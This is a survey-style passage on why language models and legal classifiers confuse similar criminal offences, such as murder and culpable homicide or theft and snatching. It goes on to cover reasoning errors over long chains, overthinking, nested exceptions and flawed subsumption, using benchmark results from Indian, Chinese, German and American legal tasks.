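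The middle fraction is close to 1 because the shared wording is about equally likely under both offences. The odds therefore depend mainly on the differing element and the first fraction, which compares how common the two offences are. The first fraction can be very large. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *From Graph to Word Bag*, collected Chinese property cases and found 28,535 thefts but only 356 cases of snatching (openly grabbing property without violence against the person), a ratio of 80 to 1. The wording that distinguishes snatching would have to be 80 times as likely in a snatching case as in a theft case to make the odds even.

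### A test on 36 Indian provisions

Paul, Prajapati and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation into the Understanding and Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, tested two language models on provisions that lawyers consider easy to confuse. Legal experts picked 30 pairs of such provisions, covering 36 sections, from the 100 most frequently cited sections of the Indian Penal Code. The team then drew 150 court cases at random from those that cite at least one of the 36. The models were GPT-4o-mini, a small closed model, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open-weight model. The paper calls the second model DeepSeek, but it is a much smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1, so its results do not describe the full model.

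Both models could quote the sections word for word when asked. But when given only the facts of a case and asked to name the applicable sections, GPT-4o-mini reached a macro-F1 of 17.07% and DeepSeek 14.81%. Averaged over the sections, GPT-4o-mini found about 16% of the cases in which a section applied. A model can evidently memorize a provision and still fail to apply it when given only the facts.

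The experts also wrote questions to distinguish the two sections of a pair. In one case, a man posing as an electrician got into a house with three others, who held a knife to a woman's neck and demanded her keys. The court applied section 392, robbery, and section 397, which covers robbery with an attempt to cause death or serious injury. The question for this pair is whether anyone used a deadly weapon, in which case section 397 applies in addition to section 392. Another question, whether the victim was hurt, distinguishes section 392 from section 394, causing hurt in robbery.

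Paul and colleagues added these questions, the full text of the sections, or both to the prompt. They chose which pairs to include for each case in two ways. In the first, they looked up the correct answer and took every pair that contained a correct section. In the second, they used the sections predicted by an older classifier, which is how a real system would have to work.

| Help in the prompt | How the pairs were chosen | GPT-4o-mini, macro-F1 | DeepSeek, macro-F1 |
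|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.07% | 14.81% |
| Expert questions | correct answer | 22.30% | 12.84% |
| Statute text | correct answer | 26.54% | 17.90% |
| Both | correct answer | 30.22% | 15.09% |
| Expert questions | classifier | 19.04% | 12.5% |
| Statute text | classifier | 21.75% | 15.2% |
| Both | classifier | 18.58% | 12.0% |

The runs that used the correct answer reveal much of it to the model. In the robbery case, the model would see the text of sections 392, 394 and 397, two of which are right. A model that listed all three would score an F1 of 0.8 on that case without reading the facts. Paul and colleagues describe these runs as an upper bound, and the 30.22% should not be read as the score a user could expect. In the automatic runs, statute text alone worked best for GPT-4o-mini and raised its score by less than five points. DeepSeek gained 0.4 points from it, which is not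 a clear gain on 150 cases. When the classifier had chosen the pairs, adding the expert questions to the statute text lowered both models' scores, probably because many of the questions then concerned the wrong sections.

Paul and colleagues also checked the models' answers to the expert questions on 60 of the cases, and concluded that the models understand the facts fairly well and fail mainly at connecting them to the law. DeepSeek answered 77.7% correctly and GPT-4o-mini 72.7%, although DeepSeek was worse at naming the sections, which supports this conclusion. However, these are yes-or-no questions about matters such as whether the victim died, and guessing would get about half of them right. Both models also got more than one in five answers wrong, and one wrong answer of this kind is enough to select the wrong offence.

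Macro-F1 also doesn't measure how often a model confuses two similar sections. It falls just as much when the model overlooks a section or adds an unrelated one as when it swaps two similar ones. With 36 sections and 150 cases, some sections may appear in only a handful of cases and still count as much as the common ones. The study shows that both models did badly on a set containing many similar provisions, but not how many of their errors were swaps.

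### Murder and culpable homicide in India

One of the printed pairs concerns killing, and it shows how easily a question can leave out the distinction that matters. Indian law starts from culpable homicide, which Indian Kanoon's *Section 299 in The Indian Penal Code, 1860* defines by three alternative mental states. Under Section 300, reproduced in Lawgist's *The Indian Penal Code*, culpable homicide is murder if the killer had a stricter version of one of those states and no exception applies.

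| Culpable homicide (section 299) | Murder (section 300) |
|---|---|
| Intention to cause death | Intention to cause death |
| Intention to cause an injury likely to cause death | Intention to cause an injury that the offender knows is likely to kill this victim, or one sufficient in the ordinary course of nature to cause death |
| Knowledge that the act is likely to cause death | Knowledge that the act is so dangerous that it must in all probability cause death or an injury likely to cause death, with no excuse for taking the risk |

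A court quoted in Legal Service India's *Section 299* called section 299 the genus and section 300 the species. Every murder is therefore also a culpable homicide, much as German scholars see *Mord* as a form of *Totschlag*, but the extra element that makes a killing murder is different in India. If A stabs the sleeping B to death there and means to kill, the killing is murder under the first row, unless an exception such as grave and sudden provocation applies. B's sleep decides the German case but is not part of the Indian definition. A model that called the Indian case murder because of perfidy would give the right label but apply a rule that Indian law does not have.

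The hard cases are in the second row. Legal Service India describes a 1985 case in which a mother reproached her son for not going fishing with others. He lost his temper, fetched an axe and struck her on the shoulder, and she died. The court found culpable homicide rather than murder, citing his sudden anger and lack of a plan. An intention to injure, a dangerous weapon and a death fit both sections. The dispute is about whether the intended injury was merely likely to cause death or was sufficient to cause it in the ordinary course of nature. A summary of the facts may contain only a few words on that.

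Section 302 punishes murder with death or life imprisonment and a fine, according to the Income Tax Department's *Section 302*. Section 304 punishes culpable homicide that does not amount to murder, and section 307 punishes attempted murder. According to the experts' key in Paul's study, section 304 applies if the victim died, and section 307 applies if the victim survived and there was a clear intention to kill.

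These questions separate a completed killing from an attempted one, but they don't settle whether a completed killing is murder. In the case of A and B, the key points to section 304 because the victim died, but the right section is 302 because A intended to kill. A model that followed the key literally would classify this murder as the lesser offence. Paul and colleagues print only five of their 30 pairs, and none of the five sets section 302 against section 304.

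India has since replaced the Penal Code with the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, which came into force on 1 July 2024, according to Law Guide's *Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, 2023 · Section 103*. The new code has 358 sections instead of 511, according to a Calcutta High Court notice. Culpable homicide is now defined in section 100 (text in Devgan.in's *BNS Section 100*) and murder in section 101, with nearly the same definitions as before. A comparison table from the Allahabad High Court matches the old sections 302, 304 and 307 to the new sections 103, 105 and 109. A model that learnt mostly from older judgments may therefore identify murder correctly in a recent case but cite a section that no longer applies. Section 103 also has a new second paragraph on killings by groups of five or more on grounds such as race, caste or language, which adds another offence similar to murder.

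### How earlier Chinese systems separated similar charges

Chinese researchers worked on this problem, which they call "confusing charges", before chatbots existed. Most of their systems were classifiers, which read the facts and choose from a fixed list of offences without writing any reasoning. Most were trained on CAIL2018, a large public collection of Chinese criminal cases. Early systems relied on experts to list attributes that distinguish the offences, and one well-known system used ten. *Knowledge-aware Method for Confusing Charge Prediction* (2020) instead took the elements of 435 charges from a legal website and supplied them to the classifier.

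Xu, Wang and colleagues wanted to find the distinguishing features automatically. Simply deleting the text that two articles share fails on the bribery provisions. Comparing Article 385 with Article 163 leaves little more than "state staff", and so does comparing Article 389, which punishes giving bribes to officials, with its private-sector counterpart, so the remaining text doesn't distinguish taking a bribe from giving one.

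Their system, LADAN, works in three steps:

1. It groups articles whose vocabulary is similar, so that the bribery articles end up close together.
2. Within each group, it represents every article as a list of numbers and subtracts what the article has in common with its neighbours.
3. It uses what is left to decide which words in the facts deserve the most weight.

In simplified form, the subtraction is

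vᵢ′ = Φvᵢ − (1/|Nᵢ|) Σⱼ Ψ[vᵢ, vⱼ] + b,

where vᵢ represents article i, the sum runs over its neighbours Nᵢ, and training sets the matrices Φ and Ψ and the constant b. In the cases of Tian and Gong, this moved the weight from the cash and the favours to the land registry and the post of company manager.

LADAN improved only modestly on earlier methods. On the smaller of two test sets, with 119 charges, its best version reached a macro-F1 of 83.1%, against 82.1% for the strongest earlier method in the comparison. On the larger set, LADAN chose the right charge in about 96% of cases, but its macro-F1 was only about 85%. Macro-F1 gives every offence equal weight, so rare offences affect it more than they affect the share of cases with the right charge.

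*Distinguish Confusion in Legal Judgment Prediction via Revised Relation Knowledge* (2024), published four years later by much of the same team, explains part of this gap. If the training data contain far more cases of taking bribes than of giving them, a classifier can learn to treat giving as taking, even though the two articles are easy to tell apart by their wording. Confusion can therefore come from uneven case frequencies as well as from similar wording in the statute.

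Li and colleagues tested classifiers on 1,000 cases each of theft, fraud, robbery and snatching. Electra, a language model pretrained on legal data and fine-tuned on their cases, classified only 355 of the 1,000 snatching cases correctly, labelling 376 as theft and 244 as robbery. When they trained it to attend to words connected with the elements of each offence, it classified 862 correctly. These counts should be treated with some caution because they imply an overall accuracy of 80% for the version without this training, while the paper reports 89% elsewhere. In one case, Zhao saw a man in a public toilet put his phone down at his feet, caught him off guard and snatched it. A simpler classifier made the typical error of choosing theft, giving weight to details such as the date and time.

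*LegalDuet* (Xu, Dai et al., 2024) trains models on contrasting cases. For each case, the method finds one similar case with the same charge and 15 similar cases with other charges or articles. Training then moves the case's numerical representation closer to the first and away from the other 15. A second exercise does the same with correct and incorrect combinations of article and charge. On the smaller CAIL set, this raised the macro-F1 for charges from 87.6% to 88.3% for the strongest starting model and from 82.3% to 83.9% for a weaker one. The groups of cases for six easily confused charges, including intentional homicide and intentional injury, also moved further apart, but that distance doesn't measure how often the model mistook a homicide for an injury.

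### What happens when one fact changes

High accuracy on real cases can hide the problem, because a classifier may rely on phrases that usually accompany an offence. *Do Charge Prediction Models Learn Legal Theory?* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2022) tests this by changing a single fact. It follows the theory that most Chinese criminal judges use, which divides every offence into four elements: the offender, the protected interest, the conduct and the mental state. Similar charges share three of these elements.

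For each of three pairs of offences, the team took 200 cases of one offence and added a fact that should turn it into the other. Snatching, for example, becomes robbery if the offender carries a weapon. They wrote one version with a knife, which is common in robbery cases, and one with a baton, which is rarer. BERT, a widely used language model, had predicted the right charge in 90% of ordinary cases. After the change, it still predicted snatching in 14.5% of the cases with a knife and 88% of those with a baton. The two weapons are legally equivalent, so the rule about weapons explains these results poorly. The model had learnt to associate knives with robbery.

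Another pair of offences was even harder to distinguish. A fatal traffic accident becomes negligent homicide if it happens on a road that is not open to public traffic. When the accident was moved to a road closed for construction, BERT kept the original charge in 79.5% of cases, and Lawformer, a network trained on legal texts, did so in 97.5%. These are small, older classifiers, and a current language model may well do better. This is still the most direct test of the problem, because it changes only the decisive fact and keeps the shared wording.

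### Language models on the same Chinese charges

The older classifiers were still useful when general language models appeared. *Enabling Discriminative Reasoning in LLMs for Legal Judgment Prediction* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2024) tested two open-weight Qwen2 models without legal training on CAIL cases. The 72-billion-parameter model named exactly the right charges in 56.2% of cases, and the 7-billion-parameter model did so in 41.7%. The scores rose only to 58.4% and 45.0% when the models were told to summarise the facts by element, list several candidate charges and compare each with the facts before deciding.

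Training on examples of this comparison had a larger effect. The small model reached 77.9%, compared with 74.1% after ordinary fine-tuning on cases and answers. The relative improvement over ordinary fine-tuning was 16.7% on the hardest quarter of charges and 1.4% on the easiest. This is consistent with comparing candidates being especially helpful for similar offences, but the "hardest" charges are those on which a trained BERT scored worst, which may be for reasons other than similarity.

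Newer open models that write a chain of thought did better. *GLARE* (Yang, Deng and Dou, 2025) measured 84.8% for the full DeepSeek-R1 and 82.5% for the smaller QwQ-32B, on a set that gave rare charges more weight than they have in court. A BERT classifier trained on such cases still scored slightly higher, at 85.8%. On charges the paper classed as difficult, QwQ-32B fell to 78.4%, and Qwen2.5-32B, which does not reason at length before answering, fell from 74.5% to 60.2%. The difficult set combines charges with fewer than 100 cases and charges that resemble others, such as robbery and snatching, so these results don't show how much of the drop comes from similarity.

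Yang and colleagues attribute the confusion to missing legal knowledge and a tendency to settle on the most likely charge without considering similar ones. Their system supplies similar charges, earlier cases with an explanation of why the alternatives do not fit, and the results of legal web searches. With all three, QwQ-32B reached 89.7% overall and 90.7% on the difficult charges. The explained cases contributed most. Without them, the model scored 80.0%, below its result with no help, whereas leaving out the extra similar charges lowered the score by only 0.1 points. A longer list of candidate charges seems to be of little use to a model without examples of how to choose between them.

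### The missing test for murder

None of this research measures how often a current open-weight model confuses murder with simple intentional homicide, the distinction at issue in the case of A and B. No English-language preprint appears to test this, though a German-language study may exist. The Chinese data can't provide this measurement because Chinese law has a single offence of intentional homicide. BenGER includes German criminal cases but scores whole solutions and does not count errors by offence.

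The closest example is a single case in *Training with Harnesses* (2026), which illustrates the error but doesn't show how common it is. Liu died of a heart attack a few hours after his nose was broken in a restaurant fight. He had coronary heart disease, and the forensic report found that the quarrel and the fight had triggered the heart attack. The correct charge was negligent homicide. The model chose it when answering directly, but switched to intentional injury when a draft-and-verify procedure showed it one-sided examples.

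A test for murder under German law could use the method of An and colleagues. It would present each killing twice, once with the victim asleep and once with the victim awake and forewarned, and count a pair as correct only if the model gets both versions right. A model that always answers "murder" would get half of the cases right but none of the pairs.

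## Losing a distinction during step-by-step reasoning

In the case of the man who died of a heart attack after a restaurant fight, the model named the right charge when it answered directly and the wrong one after a longer procedure. A chain of thought lets a model compare two offences before choosing one, but over the added steps the model can also drop or reverse a finding it had right early on.

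### How B's sleep drops out of the answer

Suppose that a model reasons as follows about A, who stabbed the sleeping B (the text is invented):

1. B went to bed without fear of attack and was therefore unsuspecting.
2. For that reason B was defenceless, and A knew this and exploited it.
3. A's motive is unknown, so there is no evidence of greed or another base motive.
4. Nothing suggests cruelty, danger to the public or a link to another offence.
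5. No murder criterion applies, so A is liable under section 212.

Everything before the conclusion is correct, but the conclusion contradicts the findings about B's sleep. Those findings are still in the model's input when it writes the last line. But the two lines just before it are both negative, which makes another negative a likely continuation. The software doesn't store "perfidy: yes" as a result that later text has to match.

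The model could also lose the distinction by continuing to raise objections until it withdraws a correct finding. It might argue that a sleeping person expects nothing at all and so cannot be unsuspecting, although the courts reject this argument for people who lie down to sleep.

*Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues, 2025) classifies errors of this kind in answers to questions on American civil procedure. The prompts contained the relevant rules, so the models did not need to recall them. One category is a wrong conclusion from correct premises, and another is a right conclusion from false premises. Mishra and colleagues argue that in the first category, the model left out a premise it needed. In the example above, the missing premise is that perfidy is itself a murder criterion and that one criterion is enough. The models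 they studied, such as GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B, are now old, but the categories still apply.

### Eight steps at 95% accuracy

A full solution to this case needs about eight findings. A caused B's death and acted intentionally. B was unsuspecting and for that reason defenceless. A exploited this, did so consciously and had hostile intent. Nothing justifies or excuses the act. If a model gets each finding right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, its chance of getting all eight right is

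0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66.

One solution in three would then contain an error. At 99% per finding, the chance rises to 92%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round. If each step succeeds with probability p, the number of steps that a model can complete without error with probability s is

n = ln s / ln p.

A model that is 95% accurate at each step has an even chance of completing about 14 steps without an error. At 99% accuracy, that rises to about 69 steps, so a small gain per step matters a great deal in long tasks.

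The 66% figure holds only if the errors are independent. If each finding is wrong in 5% of solutions and no solution contains two errors, 40% of solutions contain one and 60% are flawless. If all the errors fall in the same solutions, 95% are flawless.

Legal findings depend on each other. If a model wrongly denies that B was unsuspecting, then to be consistent it must also deny that B was defenceless for that reason and that A exploited this. The first mistake therefore leads to two more. Researchers have also studied this kind of error propagation with LEGIT, a dataset of legal issues arranged in trees.

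Errors can also lead to further errors without such a logical link. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning, and all but the smallest models almost always got the first step right. Yet Qwen3-32B, answering without a chain of thought, completed 15 turns correctly less than half the time. The team then replaced the models' earlier answers with a mixture of correct and incorrect ones. The more errors this history contained, the less accurate the next answer was, even for larger models. Models that reason before answering did not show this effect.

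Two other results conflict with a fixed error rate per step. In *seqBench* (2025), a test of planning over many steps, an error at step 5 was much more likely in an 80-step problem than in a 20-step one. *LEAD* (2026) reports that errors in long puzzles concentrate on a few hard steps. These experiments used puzzles and arithmetic, but the point about hard steps also applies to law. If seven legal findings are nearly always right and an eighth is right two times out of three, the chance that all eight are right is also about 66%. In the case of A and B, the hard finding is whether a sleeping person is unsuspecting, and more care with the other seven would achieve little.

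### From single differences to significant ones

American lawyers face a related problem when they argue that an earlier decision should not govern their case. They have to find the differences between the two cases and then work out which of them matter. Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, turned this into a test with exact answers. Each case consists of four standard facts from trade-secret law, each of which favours one side. For the harder tasks, the model also receives a diagram showing which legal concerns each fact supports and how strongly. There are three tasks:

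- Listing all distinctions. A distinction is a fact that helped the winner of the earlier case and is now absent, or a new fact that helps the side that lost then.
- Judging one distinction. A lawyer can emphasise it if the case without this fact has no other support for one of the same concerns. The opponent can downplay it if that case does have other support for one of them.
- Listing all significant distinctions, meaning those that a lawyer can emphasise and the opponent cannot downplay.

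In the paper's example, a company had lost an earlier case because it took no security measures. The company in the current case took none either, but its former employee knew that the information was confidential. This knowledge is a significant distinction because it is the only fact in the current case that supports the claim that the defendant had notice of confidentiality, and nothing in the earlier case supported that claim.

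The table shows the share of correct answers over 253 instances of each task.

| Model | Weights | All distinctions | One distinction | All significant distinctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | closed | 100% | 92.1% | 23.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | closed | 100% | 85.8% | 21.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | closed | 100% | 64.8% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | open | 100% | 78.7% | 34.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | open | 100% | 77.1% | 22.5% |
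| Qwen3-235B, no thinking | open | 100% | 30.0% | 0.0% |

Every model found the differences, but most failed to pick out the ones that mattered. Part of the drop is accumulated error, because a list counts as correct only if it is complete and contains nothing extra. But two cases with four facts each can have at most eight distinctions. If GPT-5 judged eight distinctions independently at its rate of 92.1%, it would still get about 52% of the lists right, more than twice what it achieved. The comparison is rough because the two tasks used different pairs of cases, but it suggests that combining several judgements is harder than making each one separately.

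Missing a single fact can lead a model to the wrong conclusion. In one instance, gpt-oss-120b concluded that the identical design of two products was a significant distinction. It had missed another fact in the earlier case, the use of invasive techniques, which supported the same legal issue and allowed the opponent to downplay the difference.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the length of the reasoning behind right and wrong answers. When judging one distinction, GPT-5 used an average of 3,081 tokens for correct answers and 4,456 for wrong ones. In their data, Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote slightly more for its correct answers in both of the harder tasks, although they call the pattern consistent across models. Longer reasoning may not be what causes the errors, since hard cases probably take longer and go wrong more often.

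*Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025) tested that objection on computer code and found that answers with longer reasoning were less accurate, even among problems of similar difficulty. This correlation doesn't show that long reasoning causes mistakes, since a model may write more because it has already made one. Switching the reasoning off is a more direct test, and in Zhang's study it made Qwen3-235B far worse. Long reasoning may be a warning sign in an individual answer, but that doesn't justify switching reasoning off for this task.

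### Over-critical reading of employment contracts

Experiments that vary the amount of reasoning provide better evidence that reasoning can do harm. *When Reasoning Becomes Overthinking* (Wardas, 2026) tested how four closed models classify clauses from German employment contracts by legality. *LLMs for Legal Subsumption in German Employment Contracts* (Wardas and Matthes, 2025) had used the classes valid, unfair and void for this task. A ban on assigning wage claims, for instance, has been void in standard terms since October 2021.

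Performance fell as reasoning effort rose. GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering, had the highest macro-F1 at 0.60, well ahead of the reasoning models GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro. Wardas attributes the decline to the models reading ambiguous terms too critically, and rules out poor legal understanding and failure to follow instructions.

Suppose a contract allows the employer to assign "other reasonable duties". A lawyer would probably give "reasonable" its usual meaning and accept the clause. A model that reasons at length might check whether the term covers worse-paid work or work in another city, and then conclude that the clause is void because one of these readings would be unlawful. One objection is enough to strike down the clause, however many harmless readings the model finds. If each reading carried a 5% risk of a mistaken objection, ten readings would produce at least one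 in 40% of cases. In the same way, a model could withdraw its finding that B was unsuspecting.

Section 305c(2) of the German Civil Code gives some reason for suspicion here, because it resolves doubts about standard terms against the party that uses them. The model would go wrong by treating every conceivable reading as a real doubt. Because of this rule, some answers counted as errors may be defensible, especially on clauses about which lawyers would disagree. GPT-4.1's lead over GPT-5 is also weaker evidence than the effect of reasoning effort, since the two models differ in more than whether they reason.

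### Finding clauses with thinking on and off

*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests 19 models on a simpler task with commercial contracts in English. The model receives a whole contract and a question, such as whether one party may end the contract without cause. It must copy out the relevant passage or reply that there is none. The test has 4,128 questions on 102 contracts. The models include small open-weight Qwen3 models, tested with thinking switched on and off. In the table, a missed clause is one that is in the contract but that the model said was not there.

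| Model | F1, thinking off | F1, thinking on | Missed clauses, off | Missed clauses, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.411 | 0.075 | 21.1% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.530 | 0.540 | 24.8% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.473 | 0.387 | 17.4% | 11.7% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that thinking reduces correctness, probably because it overcomplicates a simple task. Their full-precision 8B model was an exception, but two compressed versions of it also lost accuracy.

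The columns on missed clauses complicate this explanation. With thinking on, all three models overlooked fewer clauses, but two of them still scored lower. An extract counts as correct only if it covers the whole passage marked by the annotators. Calculated from the published F1 scores and a companion score that gives more weight to recall, the share of relevant clauses extracted in full fell from about 39% to 31% for the 14B model and from about 34% to 5% for the 4B model. These models often returned text that was incomplete or came from the wrong place.

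The near-total failure of the 4B model therefore looks more like trouble copying exact passages than the loss of a legal distinction. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) found that thinking helped the smallest Qwen3 models most on simple mathematics, so small size alone does not explain the failure. ContractEval is a reason to check extracts when thinking is on, but it provides little evidence about whether a model would confuse *Mord* with *Totschlag*.

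### A unless B, unless C

Some distinctions depend on an exception that has its own exception. For example, *Totschlag* normally carries five to fifteen years in prison. Section 213 of the German Criminal Code reduces that penalty if the victim provoked the offender to rage, but not if the offender was to blame for the provocation. A model that drops this last condition from its reasoning gives the lower penalty to an offender who was to blame.

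In *RuleWeaver*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on rules of this and other kinds. They took simple rules from government reports, how-to guides, contracts and books, added conditions and exceptions, and wrote 96 scenarios. Each scenario requires five rules, which the model has to find in a pool of 200 and apply in the right order. The best score was 53.8 out of 100.

Rules with exceptions were only somewhat harder for the models than other rules. The models applied them correctly 34.6% of the time, the lowest rate among the six rule types, but the highest rate was only 42.7%. The models had much more trouble carrying conclusions from one step to the next. On average, they earned 14% of the points for following the chain of dependent steps, compared with 91% for not adding outside facts. The average score fell from 68.1 in scenarios with a two-step chain to 40.0 with three steps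 and 31.2 with four. Of the answers that cited all five required rules, 75% still failed to connect the steps properly.

Yu and colleagues studied how models lose track of dependent steps with reasoning modes switched off wherever possible, so their results cannot show that long reasoning causes the problem.

### Failures that disappeared within weeks

Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, isolated nested exceptions more directly. All three work for Aethis, a company that develops a rule engine which competes with language models for this kind of work, and the engine was part of the test. Their most revealing cases come from an invented law on spacecraft crews:

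- A pilot needs 500 flight hours and a licence (A).
- Pilots aged 60 or over are exempt (B), unless the mission is orbital (C).
- Anyone with 1,000 flight hours is exempt in any case (D).

A pilot meets the requirement if A is true, if B is true and C is false, or if D is true. A pilot aged 59 with 1,000 hours and no licence qualifies by satisfying D.

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected this pilot every time. It answered 61 of the 68 spacecraft cases correctly, and all seven errors were wrongful rejections. The team repeated each of the seven cases ten times and got no correct answer in 70 attempts. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common remedy for errors, which is to sample several chains of thought and take the majority answer. If a model is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, a vote among three answers raises this to about 90%, but voting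 cannot correct a case the model always gets wrong.

A more specific prompt did not solve the problem either. Simpson and colleagues told the model to evaluate each exemption independently and warned it about chains of exceptions. Wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but the model now accepted 20 pilots who did not qualify, including some with 499 flight hours. Its correct answers fell from 61 to 44. GPT-5.4 answered all 68 cases correctly with the plain prompt and made one error with the new one. The team tried only one such prompt, so a better one may exist.

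In April, on the same test with the original prompt, Opus 4.6 improved to 67 correct answers out of 68, although the model name was the same and its provider had announced no new version. GPT-5.4 missed two of 58 construction-insurance cases in March and none in April, when the set had grown to 74. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 correct spacecraft cases to 60, a difference small enough to be chance.

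A published error rate for a closed model may therefore be too high or too low within weeks. An open-weight model on a user's own machine changes only when the user replaces its weights, so its errors stay the same and remain testable. But Aethis tested no open-weight models, so its results do not show how well they handle nested exceptions.

The models made some errors again when the team wrote 20 harder insurance cases. Opus 4.7 got 18 right, while Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 at its default setting each got 19. All three failed the same case, in which a gap between two clauses leaves the damage uninsured. GPT-5.4 had not reasoned at all at its default setting, and it solved this case when the team raised its reasoning effort to "low". Earlier versions of the paper reported poor results at low effort, but the team could not reproduce those results and withdrew them.

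### What the rule engine can and cannot take over

In the Aethis engine, a language model translates the law into formal rules, and a logic solver then applies them to the facts. The solver cannot drop an exception partway through. The engine's score of 100% on the spacecraft and insurance cases is to be expected, though, because the answers used for scoring came from the same formal rules.

A fairer comparison uses 949 cases from LegalBench, an independent collection of American legal tasks, with a language model extracting the facts for the engine. The model and engine together got 94.8% of the cases right and did significantly better overall than each of the three language models alone. Their advantage over the two Claude models was clearest on rules with several separate conditions, which the team had chosen because they suited the engine. On six randomly drawn tasks, the advantage over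 those two models was not statistically significant.

In the case of A and B, a solver would prevent the error in the invented chain of thought. Once someone has entered "B was unsuspecting", "B was defenceless" and "A exploited this", the solver returns murder. But it needs these entries as input, and deciding whether a sleeping person is unsuspecting is subsumption in the narrow sense. An over-critical model could still supply the wrong entry, and the solver would then apply the rule correctly to a wrong input.

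### When longer reasoning helps

However, there is a good deal of evidence that reasoning at length usually helps. It raised Qwen3-235B's score from 30% to 79% on Zhang's single distinctions and by 3.5 points on BenGER's new cases. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025) tested the rules of the standard American legal citation manual, and on that test GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 42.2% to 47.5% with reasoning. In the running-total experiment, DeepSeek-V3 failed within four steps when it had to answer immediately, while its reasoning counterpart R1 managed more than 100.

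These results are compatible with Wardas's if the effect depends on the task and the amount of reasoning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes a common pattern in which accuracy first rises and then falls as the reasoning gets longer. A model that answers at once is unlikely to trace a fact correctly through a diagram of legal concerns, because that takes many steps. Deciding whether "reasonable duties" is acceptable takes only a few steps, and reasoning beyond them mostly adds doubt.

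In a murder case, the model has to both carry the finding about B's sleep through to the result, which longer reasoning should make easier, and stop questioning "unsuspecting" once the courts' definition has settled the point. No study has yet varied reasoning effort on similar offences under German law, so the best setting for such cases is unknown. Opus 4.6 improved between March and April, so anyone who finds a good setting for a closed model would also have to recheck it after each update, announced or not.

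## Missing elements and invented facts in the subsumption

A model can choose the right offence and reach a result that reflects every distinction, yet still fail to show that the offence applies. The fault is then in the subsumption, where five different errors can occur.

### One element, five errors

To convict A of murder, a solution must establish that A consciously exploited B's defencelessness. A correct passage might read: "A saw that B was asleep and took advantage of this to stab B. A therefore consciously exploited B's defencelessness." The passages in the table are made-up examples that each get this element wrong in a different way.

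| Error | Constructed passage | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Element never examined | "B went to bed without fear of attack and was therefore unsuspecting and defenceless. A is guilty of murder." | The passage does not mention exploitation. |
| Element asserted without a fact | "B was unsuspecting and defenceless, and A consciously exploited this. A is guilty of murder." | No fact shows that A knew B was asleep. |
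| Invented fact | "A waited in the hall until B had fallen asleep, and so consciously exploited B's defencelessness. A is guilty of murder." | The case contains no wait in the hall. |
| Invented rule or definition | "The law presumes conscious exploitation whenever the victim is asleep. B was asleep, so A is guilty of murder." | The courts require that the offender was actually aware of the situation. |
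| Result that contradicts the analysis | "A saw that B was asleep and consciously exploited B's defencelessness. A is therefore liable only under section 212." | The finding leads to section 211. |

Four of the five passages reach the right result, so checking only the verdict would not reveal any errors in them. Such errors are still dangerous because they can produce a wrong verdict on different facts. If the room had been dark and A had believed B to be awake and ready for a fight, A would not have consciously exploited anything, and section 212 would apply. The passages with the skipped element, the bare assertion and the invented presumption would still lead to a verdict of murder, because none of them depends on what A saw.

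These errors are not always easy to tell from acceptable writing. A bare assertion does no harm where nobody could doubt the point, such as that B was a human being. A solution may also infer facts that the case does not state. B's inability to fend off the knife follows from B being asleep, but nothing in the case suggests that the attacker waited in the hall. Inventing that detail can look harmless, but in Switzerland a patient wait could count towards murder under Article 112.

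### Right answers with faulty reasoning

Mishra and colleagues used 175 questions on American civil procedure to measure how often models gave right answers with faulty reasoning. GPT-4o chose the right option 73.7% of the time, but it did so with error-free reasoning only 44.5% of the time. About four in ten of its right answers therefore contained at least one faulty step. The open-weight Llama-3-8B scored 45.1% and 13.7% on the same measures, so about seven in ten of its right answers contained a faulty step. Newer models probably do better.

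GPT-4o also checked for errors. It found about 87% of the errors that human annotators had marked in a sample, but it may have been too strict. In one question, Marla attends a two-year course in Denver and might stay afterwards. A model called her intentions "somewhat ambiguous" and correctly concluded that she is domiciled in Colorado. GPT-4o counted this description as an error, although Mishra and colleagues also describe her plans as ambiguous.

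Their categories do not show how often a model skipped an element, because they group omitted conditions, half-applied rules and wrong assumptions under "misinterpretation" and list invented facts separately. *Parthenon Law* (2026), a framework for legal AI agents, offers a rough count from longer legal work by sorting about 15,000 criticisms from an automated judge into classes by keyword. Facts or parties missing from the work account for 23.1% of the criticisms, a missing rule or condition for 9.6%, and a missing source for 4.0%. The 9.6% could be too low because the program assigns each criticism to the first class that fits, starting with numbers and dates, so a missed legal deadline may count as a date problem instead of a missing condition.

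### PROSLEX and the fight at the hospital

To check whether a model relies on the right facts, researchers need to know which facts a lawyer would have used. *PROSLEX* (Adhikary, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) identifies these facts in 1,623 documents from the Supreme Court of India, covering seven sections of the Indian Penal Code, including sections 147 (rioting), 302 (murder) and 420 (cheating). Legal experts chose cases in which the court had upheld the relevant section and marked 7,450 passages in the facts that made it applicable.

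Two experts worked on each section. The team scored the similarity of their passages from 0 to 1, based on the length of the word sequence they shared. In about 37% of cases, the score was below 0.75, and a senior expert chose the better version or wrote a new one. When the score was higher, the team kept the version with the more detailed reasoning.

Four language models then had to name the applicable sections and explain their choice, with worked examples in the prompt. Experts rated 49 explanations per model from 0 (irrelevant or contradictory) to 4 (fully supports the predicted section).

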